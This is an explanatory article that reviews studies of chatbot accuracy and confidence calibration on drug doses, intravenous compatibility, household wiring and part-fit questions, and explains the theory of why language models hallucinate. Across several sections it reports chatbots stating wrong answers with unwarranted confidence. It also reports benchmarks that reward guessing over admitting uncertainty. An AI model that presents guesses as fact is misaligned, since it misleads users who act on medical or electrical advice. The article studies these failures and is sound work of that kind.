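Al-Arkee, Falade and Paudyal (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Medicines Information*, reviewed 14 studies published up to January 2025, most of them on models that are now old. The study devoted to dosing tested three models on 462 queries and checked their answers against a standard medical textbook. GPT-4 scored highest, at 84%, though its accuracy varied by disease. In another study, an earlier ChatGPT got every pharmacy calculation right but scored only 20% on complex patient cases. Choosing the right numbers for a calculation seems to be harder for these models than doing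 the arithmetic.

A high median accuracy can be misleading. In one study in the review, Copilot's 500 answers to questions about drugs had a median accuracy of 100%, yet experts who assessed 20 of them judged 66% potentially harmful and 22% life-threatening. Neither percentage of 20 is a whole number, so these are presumably shares of the experts' individual ratings, and 20 answers are too few to represent all 500. Still, a median of 100% means only that at least half of the answers had no marked errors, and it doesn't describe the worst ones.

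Two pharmacists at a Madrid hospital have more recent figures on dosing. Rioja Díez and Prieto Romero, in *¿Qué es la inteligencia artificial sin inteligencia emocional?*, a conference talk, gave preliminary results for 40 questions, converted here from percentages to counts:

| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 31 | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 20 | 5 |
| OpenEvidence | 13 | 22 | 5 |
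| DeepSeek R1 | 12 | 23 | 5 |

OpenAI's o3 was far ahead, and DeepSeek R1 came last. Both are reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they reply, so reasoning alone can't explain o3's lead. OpenEvidence, a tool made for doctors, did no better than the general chatbots.

The zero for o3 is encouraging, but 40 questions are too few to show that it never gets a dose badly wrong. A model that was wrong on 5% of such questions would answer 40 without an error about 13% of the time (0.95⁴⁰). "Partly correct" is hard to interpret for a dose. A reply with the right amount but the wrong interval between tablets might be rated partly correct, and the patient could still take twice as much as intended.

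Early chatbots were less reliable than this. PR Newswire's *Failing to check AI-generated advice could endanger patients* (2023) reported that pharmacists at Long Island University found only 10 of ChatGPT's 39 answers satisfactory. In one unsatisfactory answer, ChatGPT said nobody had reported an interaction between the COVID-19 drug Paxlovid and the blood pressure medicine verapamil. Taken together, they can lower blood pressure too far.

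### Whether the answers sounded sure

For someone deciding whether to swallow a tablet, a wrong answer stated as fact is much more dangerous than one expressed with doubt. Researchers have mostly not recorded which kind chatbots give. Lee and colleagues came close by asking GPT-5 to organise its reply by severity, management and "reliability ratings". They didn't score the ratings, so nobody knows whether GPT-5 rated the four incomplete replies as less reliable than the rest. Pornwattanakavee and colleagues scored correctness, completeness and risk, but not certainty.

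Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, asked evaluators to consider whether an answer acknowledged uncertainty. This was one of eight criteria combined into a single quality score, which can't be broken down by criterion. On that score, all three blinded evaluators preferred physicians' answers to GPT-3.5's on 70 real queries from 2023.

The cancer-drug study is the most useful here because Sametinger and colleagues recorded two signals of doubt, one of which was refusal. Gemini declined to give 9 of its 240 answers. It refused one question on all three attempts, and four others on only one or two. A patient who got an answer to one of those four would not have known that Gemini had refused the same question on another attempt.

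The other signal was a feature that checked Gemini's statements against Google Search. It highlighted a passage in green if it found similar content online, and in orange if the content it found was likely to differ or it found nothing relevant. Sametinger and colleagues could check 985 green passages and 185 orange ones against the fact sheets. All 185 orange passages were true and the only four false ones were green, so the colours would not have helped patients spot the errors.

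### Salt and bromide

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes the best-known injury after a chatbot conversation. A 60-year-old man wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt (sodium chloride) for three months with sodium bromide he had bought online. Bromide builds up in the body and affects the brain, and he arrived at a hospital convinced that a neighbour was poisoning him. He developed hallucinations and needed weeks of hospital care.

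The doctors never saw the conversation, so they don't know what he asked, which version of ChatGPT he used, whether the reply mentioned food, or whether it included a warning that he ignored. He said he had read that bromide can replace chloride, and the doctors thought the advice was probably meant for another purpose, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its suggestions included bromide. The reply included a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

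If the man's question was like the doctors', "bromide" may have been a true answer, since some hot tub owners use bromine instead of chlorine. The question didn't state a purpose, and a chatbot that asked for one would have found out that he meant to eat it. But this is a guess, because the doctors couldn't read his conversation. The case establishes that he was poisoned after using ChatGPT, but not how certain ChatGPT sounded.

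### Two drugs in one line

Hospitals face a compatibility question closer to the ones about car parts. Critically ill patients often need more drugs at once than they have lines into their veins, so nurses run two drugs through the same tube. The drugs then mix before the blood dilutes them, and some pairs react to form solid particles, which may be too small to see. According to *Evaluation of NHS Injectable Medicines Guide users' information needs*, incompatible drugs have caused lung damage that was fatal in infants, and professional standards require staff to confirm that two drugs are compatible before combining them.

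Whether two medicines can be mixed in a tube is a separate question from whether they interact inside the body. Two medicines may be safe for the same patient and still clog the tube if they mix in it, so a chatbot that is good at identifying drug interactions could answer the wrong question.

Knowing which two drugs are being mixed isn't enough to tell whether they are compatible either. A drug stays dissolved only up to a certain concentration, which depends on the acidity of the fluid. A mixture that stays clear when dilute may turn cloudy at twice the concentration, or when the pharmacist has dissolved one drug in a different fluid. *SafeRx*, a medication safety system, therefore included compatibility data for particular concentrations and solvents.

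*Y-Site Compatibility Studies of Parenteral Nutrition and Other Intravenous Medications* (Gostyńska, Przybylski and Ogrodowczyk, 2024) reviews 15 studies of drugs that infants and children receive through the same line as intravenous feeding solutions. Of the 55 drugs, 31 (56%) were compatible with the solutions, seven (13%) were incompatible, and the evidence on the other 17 (31%) was ambiguous even after laboratory tests. For four of the 17, including the common antibiotic ampicillin, different researchers got different results.

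The correct answer for those 17 drugs is "not established", and even a chatbot with access to the whole literature couldn't honestly give a firmer one. The 31 "compatible" drugs also need care, because that rating applies only under the conditions tested, just as a parts list may restrict a pad to 330 mm rotors. Nine of the 15 studies mixed the drug and the feeding solution only in equal volumes, though the proportions at a bedside depend on how fast each one flows. The reviewers gave none of the studies their top grade for quality. Feeding solutions also differ in their amino acids and phosphate source, which can affect their stability, and researchers agree that a result for one recipe shouldn't be applied to another.

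Other drug pairs have not been tested. IVTeam's *Y-site compatibility of co-administered continuous infusion solutions* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a study by Kreysing and colleagues, who examined drugs that intensive care units typically give together but that lacked specific compatibility data. They identified 16 two-drug mixtures as incompatible. Before that study, a chatbot that found no report of a problem with one of these pairs and answered "compatible" would have been wrong, and no search would have revealed the error.

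Accuracy alone would be a poor measure of safety on this task. *A Network Visualization Query System for Multidrug Compatibility* cites a finding that up to 7.2% of the possible drug pairs in an adult intensive care unit were incompatible. A chatbot that called every pair compatible would miss all the incompatible ones while contradicting that finding on only about one pair in 14.

Direct tests of chatbots on intravenous compatibility are scarce. In one, *Evaluating the performance of two OpenAI models for clinical decision-making*, Lago Ballester, Lázaro Cebas and colleagues gave the same hospital pharmacy questions to ChatGPT-Instant, which replies quickly, and ChatGPT-Thinking, which reasons first. The two were about equally accurate on doses and on giving drugs through a feeding tube, but ChatGPT-Thinking was clearly better on intravenous compatibility (p = 0.002).

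The test behind that p-value, McNemar's, uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. If there had been ten such questions and ChatGPT-Thinking had got all ten right, the chance of a result this lopsided between equally good models would be 2 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.002. The p-value is therefore good evidence that one model did better than the other, but it doesn't show how often the better model was right. It gives a hospital a reason not to use the fast model for this job, but many members of the public use whichever model their chatbot offers first.

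A chatbot that looks up the answer avoids much of the difficulty. *AI Chatbot Development for Answering High-Alert Drug Injection Compatibility Questions* (Topattanakul, Phornprapa and Sratthaphut, 2023) describes one built for a Thai hospital using Micromedex data on 32 high-risk injectable drugs. Seven pharmacists each asked it the same 20 questions, and it answered all of them correctly, including five that were outside its purpose. A perfect score was likely because the developers took the questions from those they had used to build the chatbot, but it did have reference data to consult for the 32 drugs. The pharmacists mainly asked for it to show the evidence along with the answer.

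### Household wiring and power supplies

Published tests of chatbots on household wiring seem to be much rarer than tests on drugs, and there is no good figure for how often the wiring answers are wrong. The circuit-board tests by Qiao and Dick don't provide one, because they had a datasheet for every part, and nobody has one for the cable inside a particular wall. We can at least work out what information a chatbot would need.

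An American homeowner whose 15-amp breaker keeps tripping might ask a chatbot whether a 20-amp breaker will fit. On a 120-volt circuit, a 1,500-watt heater draws 12.5 amps and a 600-watt appliance adds 5, for a total of 17.5. A 20-amp breaker of the right brand will probably click into the panel, and the tripping will stop, so "yes, it will fit" is true in that sense.

The breaker, however, protects the wire. American rules generally limit 14-gauge copper wire to 15 amps and the thicker 12-gauge to 20. If the wire in the wall is 14-gauge, the new breaker will let it carry too much current for hours, and it may overheat out of sight. The size is often printed on the cable where it enters the panel, but an earlier owner may have extended the circuit with thinner cable. Until somebody has checked the whole run, "not established" is the correct answer, and the safe advice is to plug the heater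 in somewhere else.

The circuit a device needs also depends on how long the device runs, which its label doesn't show. American rules require a circuit rated for at least 125% of the current if the equipment runs for three hours or more. An electric car charger that draws 32 amps therefore needs a 40-amp circuit. A chatbot that only checks that 32 is less than 35 would approve a 35-amp breaker, which is too small.

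Advice that is right in one country can be dangerous in another. Many British homes have socket circuits wired as a ring, with 2.5 mm² cable and a 32-amp breaker. This works because current can reach each socket from both directions. The same cable in a single run usually gets a 20-amp breaker. If someone breaks the ring during a renovation, every socket may still work, but the cable can now carry too much current in one direction. To answer a question about adding a socket, a chatbot would need the country, the circuit layout and the result of a meter test showing whether the ring is intact.

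Power supplies for small devices are easier to check, since the ratings are usually printed on both the device and the supply. Suppose a router's label lists 12 volts DC and 1.5 amps, with the positive contact in the centre of the plug. The owner has a drawer of old supplies whose plugs all fit.

| Supply | Suitable? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 12 V DC, 3 A, centre positive | Yes | The router draws only the current it needs |
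| 12 V DC, 1 A, centre positive | No | The supply may overheat or cut out |
| 19 V DC, 3 A, centre positive | No | The voltage is too high |
| 12 V DC, 3 A, centre negative | No | The polarity is reversed |
| 12 V AC, 3 A | No | The router needs direct current |

A chatbot with clear photos of both labels has enough information to judge all five supplies correctly. If the owner writes only "it's a 12-volt adapter and the plug fits", that description matches four of the five supplies, and only one of those four is safe to use.

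Battery chargers leave less room for error. A typical 36-volt electric bicycle battery is full at about 42 volts, while a charger for a 48-volt battery charges to about 54.6 volts. Some chargers for the two batteries have the same plug. If someone connects the wrong charger and the battery's protective circuit fails to cut it off, the cells can overcharge and catch fire.

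## Does a chatbot's stated confidence match its accuracy?

Most of the studies of doses and drug mixtures recorded whether chatbots were right but not how sure they sounded. Other researchers have measured both, usually by asking a model to answer a question and give the probability that its answer is correct. This probability and words such as "definitely" and "probably" are kinds of verbal confidence, the certainty that a model expresses in its text.

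A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right.

### Scoring 100 answers

Suppose 100 Tourer owners ask a chatbot whether the pads for 300 mm rotors fit, and it tells each owner that it is "95% sure that it fits". The pads fit 80 of the cars.

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

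Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here n is the number of answers, pᵢ is the probability stated in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each right answer adds (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 to the sum, and each wrong one adds 0.95² = 0.9025. The score is (80 × 0.0025 + 20 × 0.9025) ÷ 100 = 0.1825. A lower score is better. Almost all of this score comes from the 20 wrong answers.

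Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, such as 90% to 100%, and compares confidence with accuracy in each bin b:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

All 100 answers fall into one bin, so the ECE is |0.80 − 0.95| = 0.15. The ECE can change with the number of bins, and it doesn't show whether the model was overconfident or underconfident. Researchers find the direction by subtracting accuracy from average confidence, which gives 15 points of overconfidence here.

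If the chatbot had told everyone "80%", its ECE would have been zero. That would have been more honest, but owners couldn't have used it to tell whether they were among the 20% who got a wrong answer. Confidence also has to discriminate, meaning that it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A score of 0.5 means that confidence carries no information about which answers are right, and 1 means that it separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

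Suppose the chatbot first asks each owner whether they tow a caravan. The pads fit 72 of the 80 cars whose owners don't tow and 8 of the 20 whose owners do. The chatbot can then give owners who don't tow a 90% chance that the pads will fit, and those who do a 40% chance.

| Stated chance that the pads fit | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% for everyone | 0.15 | 0.1825 | 0.5 |
| 80% for everyone | 0 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
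| 90% or 40%, depending on towing | 0 | 0.12 | 0.75 |

Correcting the number improves the Brier score a little, and asking a useful question improves it more.

An AUROC of 0.75 is typical of current models. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, found that published values for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. They also simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its error rate to 5% by declining to answer when its confidence is low, the model would also have to withhold 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28%. A shop that set its chatbot to answer only when confident would therefore turn away many customers whose part does fit.

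### Asking for a number

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The gap varied a lot between the sets, as these averages over the eleven models show:

| Questions | Stated confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|
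| Reading comprehension from the SAT | 82% | 94% |
| Multiple-choice science trivia | 91% | 96% |
| True-or-false trivia | 92% | 82% |
| Predicting a person's lifespan | 61% | 53% |
| Judging a supplied answer | 69% | 52% |
| Logic puzzles from the LSAT | 84% | 59% |

(Weighted by the number of questions, the table comes to about 81% and 72%, so the headline averages must use some other weighting or leave something out. The gap is nine points either way.)

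The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the rest. Psychologists have long seen the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. It happens because confidence changes less than accuracy does as questions get harder. Michael and colleagues tested this directly by asking the models to predict how long an American of a given sex and minimum age would live, and how likely the prediction was to be within a certain number of years of the actual lifespan. For a margin of one year, the models' confidence averaged 34%, while the true probability was under 10%. For a margin of 20 years, their confidence averaged about 81%, and the true probability was 92%.

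The hard-easy effect makes it risky to compare one model's confidence with another's. On the logic puzzles, GPT-4o averaged 86% confidence and got 36% right, while o3 averaged 82% confidence and got 97% right. Someone who saw only the confidence figures would have picked GPT-4o. If the effect also holds for questions about whether a part fits, chatbots will be most overconfident about obscure machines, whose owners probably have no other way to tell that the question is hard.

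More recent models have done better. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each. The 15 include GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort. A quarter of the questions were about physical situations, such as where a marble ends up after someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Others called for exact arithmetic or a particular word from a well-known book. The last quarter were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. A human volunteer took the same test with internet access and one minute per question.

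| Selected results | Correct | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.096 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

One of the main findings was that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model but Claude Opus 4.6 was the best calibrated. This comparison is weak because the two models' Brier scores are the same to three decimal places, and any difference hidden by rounding is smaller than each model's variation between runs. Better evidence that accuracy doesn't determine calibration comes from lower in the table, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were about equally accurate but Gemini's ECE was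 twice as high.

Five of the 15 models had a worse Brier score than 0.1875, the score someone would get by guessing at random among the four options and honestly stating 25% each time. A poor score can come from quite good answers stated with too much confidence, because the Brier score penalizes confident errors heavily and admitted ignorance only lightly. The chatbot that told all 100 Tourer owners "95%" was right four times in five, but its score of 0.1825 is hardly better than the random guesser's.

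Calibration improved quickly within some model families. Claude Opus's Brier score improved from 0.191 in version 4.1 to 0.149 in 4.5 and 0.103 in 4.6, and Claude Sonnet also improved with each version. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and fairly new model, had the worst score of all, and a shop that wants a cheap chatbot may well choose a small model.

The results on unknowable questions are the most encouraging for compatibility. The models typically gave these answers 25% confidence, the right figure for a pure guess, and were correct more often than that. So they can state low confidence when they lack an answer, at least when the question makes that obvious. But a question about a 2019 Tourer's brake pads looks like one a catalogue could answer, and a model has to detect that the rotor size is missing before it can lower its confidence.

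### Whose answer is it?

A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have given it. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six open-weight models an exam question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The same answer appeared as the model's own earlier reply in one version of the conversation and as part of the user's message in the other.

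The models were on average 18 percentage points more confident when the answer appeared to be their own. The difference was 27 points when they chose from a scale of words from "very low" to "very high", which the researchers converted to numbers. When the models gave percentages, the difference ranged from under 2 points for the larger Llama model to 35 for the larger Qwen model. For GPT-5.2, the only proprietary model in the study, it was 11 points for percentages and 22 for words.

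Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed the models each question's four options in turn, so three of every four answers were wrong. The four confidence figures for a question should add up to 100%. Depending on how the researchers asked, their total averaged between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared to be the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they came from the user. This design isolates the effect of whose answer it appears to be well, but it produces much larger calibration errors than a test that scores only the answer a model chose, so the ECE values from this study and ConfidenceBench are not comparable.

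People often check a reply such as "yes, it fits" by asking "how sure are you?", which has the model rate its own answer. If they pasted the same claim into a new conversation as someone else's, the model would probably give a lower confidence figure, and in these tests the lower figures were better calibrated.

Telling a model that an answer is its own may also explain part of the overconfidence that Michael and colleagues found. They did this when they asked models to judge supplied answers, about half of which were false. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 96% confidence on this set, but o3 averaged 54%, almost exactly the share of answers that were true, so the effect is not the same for every model.

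The findings conflict most clearly on whether models are overconfident at all. Michael and colleagues found that they usually are, except on easy questions, while Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question in ConfidenceBench, including the unknowable ones. Question difficulty can't fully explain this difference. The most likely reason is that Opus 4.6 is newer than any model Michael and colleagues tested, though the questions and instructions also differed.

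### Does reasoning help?

Michael and colleagues found that reasoning models did much better on the lifespan questions, for which the researchers could calculate the true probability of each prediction from official tables of death rates. The correlation between stated confidence and true probability averaged 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the other six. The reasoning models also gave finer estimates, stating a multiple of 5% in 61% of their answers. The other models did so in 91% of theirs, much as people do.

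Some of the reasoning models' advantage came from memory. An AI judge found strong evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 had used figures from the official tables in about 71% of their answers, and o3 in 50%. It found almost no such evidence for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, yet their calibration errors on these questions, 0.04 and 0.06, were lower than those of every non-reasoning model, so reasoning seems to have helped too. It didn't help those two models enough on the logic puzzles, where Sonnet 3.7 averaged 81% confidence and got 42% right.

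Giving a model more time to reason has had mixed effects. In ConfidenceBench, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard, then worsened slightly to 0.121 at high. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares the confidence that models stated before and after solving a problem. Confidence after solving was often the better guide, but on logic questions Claude Sonnet 4.6's ECE rose from 0.341 to 0.472 and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695. Solving the problem left it more overconfident and made its confidence less useful for spotting errors. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment by Lacombe and colleagues in which longer reasoning also made calibration worse.

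Many chatbots let users read some of their reasoning, which often contains remarks such as "wait, I'm not certain about this". *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), an analysis of 15,282 reasoning records from 15 models, found that training a model to reason makes it acknowledge uncertainty more often. But these acknowledgements often didn't predict whether the answer was right, and were sometimes associated with wrong answers.

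### From numbers to words

People rarely ask a chatbot for a probability, so they usually have to judge its confidence from the wording of its reply alone. Studies that ask for numbers can overlook this wording. Michael and colleagues, for instance, had to leave out 54 replies in which a model wrote something like "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because their scoring method couldn't handle them.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, devised a way to test a model's wording. They first estimated the model's internal uncertainty by asking it the same question 20 more times and counting how many of the new answers contradicted the original. If a chatbot tells a Tourer owner that the pads fit, but eight of the 20 new answers contradict it, its intrinsic confidence in the original answer is 12 ÷ 20, or 0.6.

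The next step was to score how decisive the wording is, from 0 to 1, according to the probability that a reader would take from it. The faithfulness of a reply with one claim is then:

faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence|

A flat "it fits" has a decisiveness of about 1, so it scores 0.6. If readers take "it probably fits" to mean 70%, that reply scores 0.9.

This tests whether a chatbot's wording matches how consistent its answers are, not whether they are correct. A chatbot that gives the same wrong answer 20 times out of 20 gets a perfect score if it states that answer without hedging. The chatbots that repeated their mistakes about Thai patients' medicines over two weeks might have scored well.

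The researchers tested five models from the GPT and Gemini families on two sets of factual questions. To compare the models fairly, they averaged the scores so that every level of intrinsic confidence counted equally. A model that always sounds certain scores 0.5. With an ordinary prompt, none of the models hedged, and they scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Telling them to hedge when uncertain raised the best score to 0.70, but the hedges were often misplaced. The models hedged some answers that they gave consistently and stated others flatly even though they kept changing them.

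*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on a larger scale, with 16 models and ten sets of questions. The models' average scores were between 0.36 and 0.54 without any instruction about uncertainty, and between 0.50 and 0.62 with the best simple instruction for each set. Prompts that told a model to reflect on its own certainty improved faithfulness by up to 61%. Liu and colleagues also tried three existing methods for matching confidence to accuracy. Two of them made the wording much less faithful, lowering scores from between 0.5 and 0.65 to below 0.3. A developer who improves a chatbot's percentages therefore can't assume its prose will improve too.

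Perhaps models use hedges consistently but not in the way people do. If a model always wrote "I think" when its intrinsic confidence was about 0.9, a reader could learn what the phrase meant for that model. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for such model-specific meanings in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They told the models to hedge when uncertain, then calculated the average intrinsic confidence of the sentences containing each hedging phrase.

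The meanings were fairly stable within one type of question. For GPT-5, the average learned from some questions was off by 0.11 on others of the same type, but by 0.26 on other types. The phrases also had similar meanings, so "probably" meant much the same as "I think". For most models, the phrases ranked in a similar order from one set of questions to the next, partly because Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as a phrase. When they left it out, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for one Qwen model. It seems readers can learn something from whether a model hedges, but not much from which hedge it uses.

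### Questions closer to shopping

Most of these tests used exam or trivia questions, and in many of them the chatbot had to give its confidence as a number. A shopper who asks about a part doesn't ask how confident the chatbot is, and gets an answer in ordinary prose. None of the tests covered whether a part fits, so applying their results to compatibility takes some guesswork.

Technical questions seem to produce a similar pattern to trivia. *From Conversation to Evaluation* (2025) reports that in a test on software development, answers with higher stated confidence were more often right, but every model was overconfident.

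*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) is the test closest to shopping. It gave four models the recent choices of about 300 people in each of three catalogues (films, local businesses and toys sold on Amazon). The models recommended ten items per person and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They had to name the items from memory, as a chatbot does when it gives a part number without looking it up.

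Almost all the films were in the catalogue, but between 49% and 61% of the toys were not, depending on the model. Some of the missing toys may be real products sold by other shops. It was also difficult to tell whether two product names meant the same toy. The AI judge that matched them disagreed with a person on about 22% of a sample of toys, though it made roughly equal numbers of false matches and missed matches.

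The models' confidence hardly changed with their accuracy. Across all the models and catalogues, average confidence stayed between 67 and 86, while the share of suggested items that were really in the catalogue ranged from 39% to 99%. The same models were therefore underconfident about films and overconfident about toys, by 24 to 43 points. Discarding low-confidence suggestions changed the share of missing items by at most 1.65 percentage points, so it didn't solve the problem.

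Ravikumar suspects that the models, when asked how confident they were, rated the recommendation rather than their certainty that the item was in the catalogue. The same could easily happen with parts. If a chatbot recommends a brake pad and adds that it is "90% confident", the figure might reflect the brand's reputation more than the size of the rotor.

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, come closest to the Tourer problem, because they studied questions with a deciding fact missing and didn't ask the models to state their confidence. They put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, each question in a complete and an incomplete form. One complete question asked which tribe Geronimo was a chief of, and its incomplete form asked only "Of which tribe was this chief?"

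When a question was incomplete, the models asked for the missing information or declined to answer about a third of the time. They answered the rest and got 52% of those answers wrong, compared with 39% for the complete questions. A model might be even less likely to ask for missing details about a Tourer, because "this chief" obviously refers to someone the user hasn't named, while a make, model and year can look like enough information.

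The models hedged 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones, so hedging was only a weak sign of error (AUROC 0.56, where 0.5 is no better than guessing). They hedged wrong answers slightly more often when the question was incomplete (27%) than when it was complete (22%), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Some of the other 75% of wrong answers were also qualified. Sadi and colleagues reserved "hedged" for wording such as "I think" or "might", and put "likely" and "generally" in a middle category with plain statements. Only 2% of the wrong answers used emphatic words such as "definitely". The researchers also told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged caveats. An ordinary chatbot that is free to answer at length might hedge more.

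Still, a short conditional answer would have met that instruction. When the models answered an incomplete question, they could have named the person they assumed it was about, just as a chatbot can write "fits if your front rotors measure 300 mm". They stated such an assumption, or pointed out that something was missing, in only 27 of 471 answers.

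## Why do chatbots state guesses as facts?

A chatbot that gives the wrong part number without showing any doubt has failed in two ways. Researchers have proposed several causes, and some explain the wrong answer much better than they explain the missing doubt.

### Facts that appear only once

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. Suppose Corran's number for the Tourer's 320 mm brake pads is CB-40718. The documents probably include enough Corran part numbers for the model to learn that pad numbers are "CB-" followed by five digits. But nothing about the pads implies 40718 rather than 40731, so the model can get the digits right only by learning them from the documents or by luck. If it has learned the format but not the number, it can produce a wrong number that looks real.

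Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a pretrained model can be bound to make errors like this even if its training text contains no mistakes. Their argument, applied to part numbers, goes roughly like this:

1. Part numbers are arbitrary, so a model can't work out from other facts whether an unfamiliar one is right.
2. New text keeps bringing up facts that were not in the training text. The share of training facts that appear exactly once is a good estimate of how often this happens. If 20% of the statements about part numbers are one-offs, about 20% of future statements will be new.
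3. A model that predicts text well has to match this rate, so about 20% of the part-number statements it generates will be ones it has never seen.
4. There are vastly more wrong numbers than right ones, so nearly all of these new statements will be false.

The simplest version of their result holds with at least 99% probability:

hallucination rate ≥ one-off share − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

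n is the number of training documents, each containing at most one fact. Miscalibration is the gap between how often the model generates statements and how often they occur in real text, not the confidence it expresses in words. With five digits, each part has one right number and 99,999 wrong ones, so the third term is 0.003. With a million documents, the last term is 0.007. If 20% of the facts are one-offs, a perfectly calibrated model would state a false number at least 19% of the time.

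Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". They start from the idea that writing a true statement is at least as hard as recognising one. Any language model can serve as a true-or-false classifier, by counting a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above a cut-off of 1 ÷ (number of possible errors). The researchers imagine testing this classifier on a mixture of half true statements and half random errors, and prove that:

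error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid answers ÷ possible errors) − miscalibration

A model with no information about the pads' five digits gives each of the 100,000 possible numbers the same probability, which is just below the cut-off of 1/99,999. The classifier therefore rejects every number and gets the true half of the mixture wrong, so its misclassification rate is 50%. The model's miscalibration is zero, so the formula gives an error rate of at least 99.999%, which is also how often a random guess would be wrong.

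These proofs don't show that chatbots must hallucinate. They apply only to pretrained models, before the further training that turns them into chatbots, and only if those models are calibrated as predictors of text. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no such errors, but it would predict text very badly. The proofs also assume that no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than the rest. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one version of Kalai and Vempala's bound gives no information once the training collection is too large relative to the number of unseen statements. A further assumption about how probability is spread over those statements removes the problem.

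The argument also doesn't cover facts that appear many times. Hundreds of shops may list the brake pads for a popular car, and the proofs give no reason to expect a model to get those wrong. Kalai and Vempala make the same point about academic references, which chatbots have been notorious for inventing even though most references appear in several places. They suggest the models may lack the capacity to store so many details.

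Compatibility, though, usually depends on a pairing, such as which part fits which car. The part number CB-40718 might appear on a thousand pages but be linked to Tourers with the towing package on only one. The rare-fact argument could then explain why a chatbot gives a real part number for the wrong car. The proofs can't establish how many such pairings appear only once; that would have to be measured.

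The argument explains less about the confident tone. One possible reason is that parts catalogues and forum replies mostly give numbers without caveats, so a model trained on them will do the same. But adding more admissions of ignorance to the training text wouldn't be enough to stop the errors, because the extended proof holds even when the text contains many such admissions.

### Tests that reward guessing

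Later stages of training can reduce these errors a lot, but Kalai and colleagues argue that they persist partly because of how developers compare models. Most popular tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

Suppose a model is 30% sure of its best answer. If it guesses on 100 such questions, it can expect 30 points, while a model that admits it doesn't know gets zero. Guessing would pay even at 1% confidence. The proposed remedy is to subtract L points for each wrong answer and to state this in the question. A guess with probability p of being right then has an expected score of:

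p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero only if p is greater than L ÷ (1 + L).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for a guess at 30% | Guessing pays above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.3 − 2.1 = −1.8 | 75% |
| 9 | 0.3 − 6.3 = −6.0 | 90% |

(The 2025 paper pairs the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests, nine of which gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave a little, but its instructions suggested that such a reply might score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

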